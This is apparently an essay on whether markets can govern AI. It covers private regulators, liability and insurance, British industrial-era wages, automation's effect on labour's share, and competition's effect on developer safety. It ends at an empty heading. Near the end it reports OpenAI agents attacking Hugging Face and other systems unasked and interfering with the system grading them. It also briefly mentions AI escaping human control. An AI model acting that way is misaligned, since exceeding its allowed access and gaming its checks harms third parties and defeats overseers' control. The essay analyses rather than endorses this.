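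Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They shouldn't be able to win business by being lenient, because the government measures results and can revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. Hadfield and Clark think this would attract money and engineers to inventing better safety tools, which they don't expect governments to do well. The government still needs enough expertise to judge the regulators, and enough regulators that it can close one down.

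They also apply the plan to biological weapons. A frontier developer would have to hire a licensed team to try to get dangerous help from its model, and a panel of experts would decide whether the team's methods justified "high confidence" that attackers couldn't get the same help. This is a weaker check than an accident rate. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare regulators by their clients' crash rates, but pandemics are too rare for a similar comparison, so a regulator with poor methods could keep its licence for years.

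How the government pays these regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators that each decide whether to invest in good detection, and AI companies that see this decision before choosing how careful to be. Suppose good detection costs a regulator $1 million, and the government pays it $2 million for catching an unsafe company. Once companies know the regulator has good detection, they are careful, so it catches nobody and loses $1 million. It then has no reason to keep investing, and companies can go back to being careless.

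Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless it misses something it should have caught. A good regulator with careful clients then makes $1 million, while a bad one with careless clients makes nothing. This works only if the government finds out what the regulator missed.

Another objection is that developers would choose and pay the people who certify them. Banks did the same with credit-rating agencies before 2008, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judges their safety and loses money if it is wrong. The insurer would have a stronger incentive to judge accurately, but only for losses it could pay.

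Some versions of private regulation would also weaken liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed protecting developers who volunteer for private certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The $5 trillion cyberattack in his later example is misuse of this kind. If Ball is right that lawsuits hardly deter an attack that large, society loses little by giving up those lawsuits. But the protection would also cover smaller attacks whose damage a developer could afford to pay for.

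Governments have only begun to try private regulation. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. A California bill that offered a liability shield failed.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Existing laws on frontier AI rely more on disclosure than on making companies pay. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out that California's law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Victims can still sue under ordinary law. New York's similar act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

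Neither state requires developers to hire outside auditors. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require this of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue from January 2028. Those auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal proposal under which auditors would instead judge whether the company's precautions are adequate.

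The European Union has stricter rules, which require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its second-quarter 2026 level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times California's limit.

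### Which risks these tools can price

Harm to the buyer is the easiest to price because the buyer and seller have a contract, and most losses are small and frequent enough for an insurer to estimate. Sellers already have a commercial reason to prevent these losses, and liability strengthens it.

Liability probably makes the most difference to third-party harm, because victims can sue to make the company pay. It works when they can trace the harm to a company that has the money, but works badly when somebody anonymous has used a modified open-weight model or when each victim's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

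None of the three tools can address concentrated gains. If an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, the staff generally can't sue the company for making their skills less valuable, and a safety regulator would have no accident to investigate. A government that wanted to spread the gains would need taxes, public spending or different rules on ownership.

Making companies pay for harm only partly works for a shared catastrophe. Lawsuits and insurance make companies take account of damage only up to what they and their insurers can pay. A fee like Trout's avoids that limit, but the government has to know how much to charge. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies a fee of $100 billion a year, while a risk of 1 in 100,000 justifies $1 billion. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by at least that much, and if the fee is far too low, companies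 will pay it and continue as before. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that a limit on quantity is better than a price when damage rises steeply beyond some point. His argument supports limiting what AI developers may build or release, or how fast they may proceed.

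## Did past gains spread by themselves, and would they if AI did most of the work?

Even if AI companies paid for all the harm they did, most people could still receive little of the wealth AI created. Optimists reply that past technologies made almost everyone richer. Figures on world poverty and innovators' profits support this, but they cover long periods and don't show how long workers waited for their share, or whether they would have got it without political reform.

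### Sixty years of slow wages

Britain industrialised first, so it is the usual test case. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years to 1900, output per worker grew by about 177 percent and wages by about 150 percent, but workers gained very little in the first sixty years, which was longer than most people's working lives. Allen named those sixty years after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to more than 40. Labour's share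 didn't recover fully until about 1900.

Some economic historians dispute this account. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's wage series also has a pause, though a milder one.

Nicholas Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because a mill owner compares wages with the price of cloth, while a weaver compares them with the price of bread and rent. If cloth gets cheaper and bread doesn't, workers can keep their share of national income and still be hardly better off. Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is a poor example of machines reducing labour's share, though even on his account workers' living standards lagged well behind output.

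Some workers did much worse than the average. Acemoglu and Johnson (*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, 2024) point out that the real wages of cotton weavers didn't rise for decades, even though cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo had believed machinery would help workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson think what happened in textiles changed his mind.

Machines at first helped Britain's handloom weavers but later ruined their trade. In the late eighteenth century, mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful. Weaving was still done by hand, so weavers were in great demand. Then newcomers crowded into the trade, and factories installed power looms. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from more than 20 shillings in the first years of the nineteenth century to less than 10 by the 1820s. The number of handloom weavers fell from roughly 240,000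 around 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The alternative was often a factory job, with unhealthy conditions and close supervision.

### Why wages caught up

Allen thinks the pause ended because of investment. The new technology let each person do more work, but Britain had too few of the mills, docks and houses they needed. Firms couldn't easily use extra workers in place of buildings and equipment, so capital became more valuable. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits paid for more investment. By the middle of the century, Britain had enough capital to match its technology. After that, investment raised the demand for workers, and wages grew along with output.

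To test this explanation, Allen built a model and fitted it to the division of British income in 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the pause and the recovery, which he hadn't built into it. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, since the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages still rose.

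Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or if other industries hire enough people. The railways created new work for drivers, signalmen, clerks and engineers, and opened distant markets to other firms, which then hired more staff. Recent automation has done less of this. *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's paper, says that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected.

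### What reform added

Another explanation is that the gains spread in large part because of politics. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi described a "double movement" in the history of capitalism. Governments first extended markets to labour and land, which meant treating people's working lives and surroundings as goods for sale. This did so much damage that people of many political views demanded protection from it. In Britain, the results included limits on factory hours, legal trade unions, public health laws and eventually pensions. Polanyi thought some such reaction was inevitable, but not always benign. He saw fascism as another response to the failures of the market.

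It is hard to argue that reform ended the pause in wages, because wages began to rise around 1840, when only about one man in five could vote. Most working men in the towns got the vote in 1867, and many in the countryside only in 1884. Unions had only about 750,000 members in the late 1880s. The economic historian Peter Lindert estimated that in 1880 Britain spent less than 1 percent of its national income on poor relief and other social transfers. One early reform, the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, may have helped, but it made the market freer by removing tariffs on imported grain. It also may not have mattered much, since Allen's model reproduces the recovery without it.

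The case for crediting reform is stronger for improvements that workers couldn't buy with higher wages, such as sewers. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. It didn't clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s, when city governments were spending heavily on water and sewers. Wages had started to rise three decades earlier. An 1844 law also required factory owners to fence dangerous machinery. The evidence on child labour is more mixed. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, but the economist Clark Nardinelli has argued that better machinery and higher family incomes were already taking children out of the mills.

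The market eventually spread much of the gain from industrialization in nineteenth-century Britain, with little help from unions or the welfare state. It did much worse at containing the dangers of industrial life. This history is therefore stronger evidence for trusting markets with AI's effects on wages than with its safety.

Reform did more to spread wealth in the twentieth century. In Britain, the richest 1 percent owned roughly two-thirds of private wealth before the First World War and about a fifth by 1980. Wars destroyed some fortunes, steep taxes on income and inheritance reduced others, and more people came to own their homes.

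The economic and political explanations also support each other. Strong demand for labour makes unions more powerful, because a strike is a serious threat only if the strikers are hard to replace. Unions can then win a larger share of what their members produce. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages are unlikely to keep up with productivity if workers have no such power. Governments also had reason to listen to workers, whom they needed as taxpayers and soldiers. On either explanation, workers gained partly because employers or governments needed them.

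### If machines no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they couldn't function without people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 percent. People earn money by working and influence what firms produce by spending it. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to its owners, and firms would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

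This could happen without any company wishing anyone harm, because a firm that kept people in jobs AI could do better would lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, they struggle to afford necessities in a very rich world. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is significant because millions of people losing their jobs would probably try to interrupt that progress.

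In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain the economics using hammers as an example. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when owners accumulate more hammers than workers can use, owners earn less per hammer and workers earn more. In the past, this kept capital's share of income from growing indefinitely. But if hammers could swing themselves, owners could keep adding them and each would still be useful.

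Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how readily firms replace workers with equipment when wages rise. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. In a standard model of the economy,

capital's income / labour's income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

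where K/L is the amount of capital per worker, σ is the elasticity, and a sets the starting division of income. Suppose that capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, and that capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output per worker | Growth in wages | Labour's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 144% | 94% |
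| 1 | 151% | 151% | 60% |
| 2 | 248% | 86% | 32% |
| Infinite (machines are perfect substitutes) | 360% | 0% | 13% |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is low, extra machines mainly benefit workers. Allen estimated it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810, and this low elasticity is why wages recovered once investment had caught up. Most modern estimates are also below 1. At 2, wages still rise, but owners get most of the gain. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, owners get all of it. Workers can even lose, because an employer won't pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. If that cost falls, wages fall too, as they did for the handloom weavers.

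Trammell and Patel expect that AI and robots will eventually become good enough that almost all income goes to capital. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, every standard model of automation and growth produces this result if automation goes far enough. But Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calls this outcome a "knife-edge" case. For labour's share to reach zero, either people must have no advantage left in any task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour indefinitely. For capital to keep growing that fast, investors must always earn enough to cover the loss of value on old equipment and still make a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, however much capital they already have. Rapid progress makes this harder because AI equipment soon becomes obsolete. A $100,000 robot that loses 30 percent of its value in a year has to earn about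 $35,000 that year to give its owner a 5 percent return.

Albrecht thinks it more plausible that capital's share rises to 50, 60 or 70 percent and then stops. This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share will disappear, but owners could still get all the gains. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 60 to 30 percent, workers as a group would earn exactly what they did before.

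People may also keep wanting some things from other people. Diners might prefer a human waiter, and fans might not pay to watch robots play football. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson is hopeful about human work but allows that this might be wishful thinking. Such preferences could support many jobs if people spent most of their extra wealth on human company and performance. But customers would need an income, and in an automated economy the richest would be the owners of capital.

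### Signs in the job market

So far, the evidence suggests AI may be making it harder for young people to start certain careers, while most workers have kept their jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that AI could help with or do.

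Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly helps people with their work.

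Base pay in these jobs has changed much less than employment. But workers who can't get them may earn less elsewhere, as when a programming graduate ends up working in a shop. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that graduates with the most exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

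Using a much broader measure, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth between 2005 and 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers also think firms are cutting back on hiring more than they are laying people off.

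Neither study proves that AI is the cause. The Burning Glass figure depends on extending an old trend, and its researchers say high interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they account for workers' education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their own data. But they find that the divergence has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms, which makes it harder to blame all of it on interest rates or a slump in the technology industry.

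Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, without a noticeable fall in total employment, which resembles the American pattern. However, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment up to December 2025 had generally grown whether or not a job was exposed to AI. A newer study by the same agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Something other than AI must be holding back young Canadians in those jobs, and it may be holding back young Americans too.

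Even if AI caused the entire American shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be only about 1 percent of employment, far from AI doing most of the work. The fall in junior hiring may still matter later. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for jobs they think machines will soon do. Firms that hire few beginners now will have fewer experienced staff in ten years, which would give them another reason to automate.

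### Cheap goods, shares and votes

If wages stopped spreading the gains, AI might still benefit people by making goods and services cheaper. A family with a modest income would be much better off if tutoring, legal advice and most medical advice cost almost nothing. But cheap services don't create more land, and data centres compete with households for electricity. In the worst scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become harder to afford even as the economy grows. The British experience was a milder version of this, as cheap cloth did little for workers who spent most of their money on food and rent.

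Companies need customers, but those customers don't have to be ordinary households. This weakens a related reply, that companies can't let everyone become poor because they would have no one to sell to. Nvidia earns most of its money from other companies, and technology firms already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment and buildings for the AI boom. No company can keep the public prosperous by paying its own staff more, because they will spend nearly all of the extra money elsewhere.

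People could also receive the gains as shareholders. If everybody owned an equal stake in the world's companies, a shift in income from wages to profits wouldn't matter much. But Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that share ownership is far more unequal than wealth in general. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't become more productive as AI improves.

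Many of the fastest-growing AI companies have also been closed to ordinary investors. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Small investors can own part of a private AI company indirectly, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Anthropic's planned share offering would let them buy shares in the company directly, but only after private investors had gained from several years of growth.

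That leaves government redistribution, which Trammell and Patel think full automation would make easier in some ways. Governments now limit taxes partly because they want people to work hard and start businesses. If machines did all the work, this reason would mostly disappear. Voters might also feel that inherited shares were less deserved than wages.

However, investors can move their capital to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. If investments return 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. If they return 100 percent, this takes a year. Today a company that moves also has to find skilled workers in the new country, but a company with fully automated factories would not. Countries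 would therefore have to agree on a tax, and any country that refused could attract enough investment to outgrow the others.

Voters would also need to keep control of their governments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Several oil-rich autocracies already have this problem. Norway shared its oil wealth widely, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that people can preserve democracy deliberately. They compare it to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and office workers now get at the gym.

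They also suggest that people no longer needed for production might keep some power because they could still cause destruction, perhaps with the help of AI. This is an uncomfortable basis for sharing wealth, because the ability to make biological weapons is one of the main dangers of AI. A society that kept such weapons out of people's hands would have to find another way to protect their political influence.

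Any plan to share capital also assumes that people still own it. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz lists this among the unstated assumptions in Trammell and Patel's argument, along with humanity continuing to thrive and property rights holding indefinitely. If AI systems escaped human control, shares might not be worth much.

### How governments might share the gains

Anyone who relies on voters to redistribute the gains is relying on political reform, and has given up the claim that markets would spread the gains by themselves. There are several proposals for how to redistribute them.

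Trammell and Patel favour a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. Inheritance taxes should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had saved in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would also make it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Nobody can move land abroad to escape a tax, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, so taxing land couldn't do much about inequality by itself.

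Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as production needed them. Investors would build fewer machines, so each worker would have less equipment and earn lower wages. The easier it is for investors to move their money, the more of the cost falls on workers, who mostly stay where they are. This is a strong argument against adopting the tax today. But a government that waits until labour has lost most of its value may find that the owners of AI have become too powerful to tax.

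Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use some of the revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. In effect, he wants the government to preserve the bargaining power that helped workers share in earlier gains.

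Acemoglu and Johnson hope to keep labour essential by using AI to create new tasks for people. Trammell and Patel think this cannot work for ever. They may be right about the very long run, but people would still benefit from decades of better jobs. Sperling's plan could also last longer than they expect, since voters could choose to keep paying human carers and teachers even after machines can do the work more cheaply.

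A public investment fund would avoid some of the problems with taxing capital. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A government could similarly buy shares in AI companies at the market price and pay everyone a dividend, without reducing what private investors earn. But the government would have to find the money now, and taxpayers would lose money if the companies failed. The fund would also give the government and everyone who received the dividend a financial reason to oppose safety rules that reduced the companies' profits.

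## Has competition made AI developers less careful?

Critics of market self-correction think competition makes AI developers careless. Their race models explain why it might, but they can't show how real companies behave. Other industries offer better evidence, because researchers can compare firms with many rivals to firms with few.

### Garages, hospitals and airlines

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, usually at a private garage. Drivers whose cars fail must pay for repairs, so many would like a lenient garage, though strict testing would mean cleaner air for everybody. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in a car's chance of passing. Because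 only 7 percent of cars failed, that rise is equivalent to passing about 1 in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, in case stations with more rivals nearby had tested cleaner cars. Stations that test only one organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they didn't pass more cars when other stations were nearby. Among ordinary stations, nearby rivals raised pass rates mainly for cars from before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch stations, got no extra leniency.

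New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones. The price was fixed, so they couldn't attract drivers by charging less, and 40 percent of them closed within a year. This fits the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which a newcomer to the AI market gains customers by being less careful than the established company.

Competition saved lives in English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service, which treats patients for free, began to offer them a choice of five hospitals. The government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so a hospital could earn more by attracting patients but not by undercutting its neighbours. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the reform. Hospitals with many others nearby now had to compete for patients, while isolated ones faced little extra pressure.

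*When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports that the final version of a study by Gaynor and colleagues found heart attack patients' survival was 2.3 percentage points higher where competition was strongest than where it was weakest. The competing hospitals didn't spend detectably more. Before the reform, hospitals with many neighbours had higher death rates. Gaynor and colleagues made the same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect, so the improvement probably wasn't already under way.

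In the 1990s, the same health service had made hospitals compete mainly on price, when buyers had little information about quality. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that competition increased heart attack deaths and shortened waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had neglected aspects of care that buyers couldn't see in order to improve the visible ones.

| | Who suffered from low standards | What buyers could see | Effect of more competition |
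|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Everyone who breathed the exhaust | Whether the car passed | More lenient tests |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Patients | Prices and waiting times, but little about quality | Shorter waits and more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Fewer deaths |

Fixed prices can't explain the difference, because the testing stations had them too. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers want, which was survival for patients and a passing result for drivers. Competition improved safety when the customers were the people in danger and could tell which supplier was safer.

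Some AI products meet both conditions. A company whose chatbot gives its customers bad advice will probably find out and can change supplier. But a business can't easily tell whether an AI agent would behave differently outside a test, so in that respect it is like a hospital buyer in the 1990s. A user who finds a model's safeguards annoying, or who wants help with a crime, is like a driver looking for a lenient garage. AI companies might also look for lenient auditors if they were allowed to choose their own.

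Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4 percent lower. At the industry's average rate in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The link also appeared when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so good management alone didn't explain it. It seemed strongest at smaller airlines, with no clear effect at the largest.

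Rose measured profit rather than competition, but she also found no rise in the risk of accidents after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1978, perhaps because the safety rules stayed in force. A later study of 133 airlines found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. A company just short of its target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety. If AI companies behave the same way, the risky time is when one more release would let them meet a sales target, rather than when they are losing the most money.

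### An experiment with an imaginary race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people to play the part of rival companies. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player also earned some money, in units worth 2 pence:

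| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this depended on the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent in different groups.

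Even with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would make 59 units. If one of them instead chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the race outright and, allowing for a risk of about 7 percent of losing everything, could expect to make about 103 units.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they weren't. People's general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

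The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Their odds of choosing it were about twice as high, which would raise an even chance to about two in three.

The title of the paper refers to a weaker result. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the pattern disappeared and may have reversed. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned in advance, both patterns fell just short of the usual standard of significance.

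The experiment also can't show whether competition made people careless, because everyone had exactly one rival. A better test would give some participants the same choices with nobody to race against. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment left out harm to other people, which critics worry about most. It does suggest that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. If so, a single reckless developer could make the others less careful.

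### Shorter tests and looser promises in 2025

Reported cuts to safety testing at OpenAI give critics some reason to worry. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the tests, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that testing had also become less thorough. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the new schedule "reckless".

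When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI referred it to the company's newly updated safety policy. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. OpenAI was making more use of automated tests that it could run quickly on many models, and a model that differs only slightly from the last one may need less checking. But automated tests are best at finding problems that somebody has already thought of. An expert with several months to experiment is more likely to find new ones.

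OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

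The reasoning is that a company prevents little by refusing to give dangerous help that anybody can already get from another company's model. That may be true in a particular case, but the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If safeguards could be scored out of ten and one company released a model with safeguards of 3, a company that had promised 8 could go down to 4 and still be more protective. OpenAI would itself decide whether the extra risk was small enough. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024, though it also said that if Anthropic relaxed its safeguards for this reason, it would press the American government to regulate.

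A clause like this shows that a company expects pressure from competitors, but not that it has given in to that pressure. The rest of OpenAI's revision made the policy stricter in some ways and looser in others. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. The company also stopped testing specifically for persuasiveness, although recent models had already reached its "medium" risk level for persuasion.

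Other evidence from 2025 suggests that developers were taking more care. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. In July, Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model so that OpenAI could do more safety tests, because a company cannot recall such a model once people have downloaded it. In some of these tests, OpenAI examined how dangerous the model could become if somebody retrained it for harmful purposes. Chinese rivals were already releasing strong open-weight models, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry. It released the model in August, after a few weeks' delay.

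### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. In Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

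This is close to a direct statement that competition made a developer weaken its policy. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions would rarely be met in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that companies will take the fewest precautions.

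Kaplan's argument may still be right. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the most capable AI might come from companies that took less care. The old promise might also have been less valuable than it looked, since a company under enough pressure could always rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did. But the promise was awkward to break, which gave Anthropic some reason to keep it, and rewriting the policy removed that reason.

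The new version was stricter in other respects, requiring Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks from its models and, in some cases, to have outsiders review them. Two months later, in April, the company withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. These included some of the largest technology companies, so Anthropic didn't have to give up all of the revenue. Even so, it chose not to sell a leading product to many other customers who would have paid for it.

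### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other computer systems without being asked to. They also tried to interfere with the system grading their work.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable group with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He runs a rival company, so he has a reason to draw attention to OpenAI's failures. But he also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

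The incident shows that OpenAI didn't have adequate control of its agents. By itself, it doesn't show that competition was the reason, because a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake. The case for blaming competition would be stronger if OpenAI had known about the problem and carried on to save time.

A New York Times report on 29 September suggests that competition may have made AI developers less careful. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its finding that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That fits the critics' account if the executives were worried about falling behind, but they may have thought the warnings were wrong. Large companies receive many internal warnings, and newspapers report the ones that come true. To judge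 the executives fairly, we would need to know how specific these warnings were and how often similar ones had been false alarms.

OpenAI did become more cautious in some ways after the incident. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators and, according to Basu, said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he thought new shareholders might make such decisions harder. But the company was reportedly still trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, who might also apply pressure.

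### What outsiders found at Anthropic

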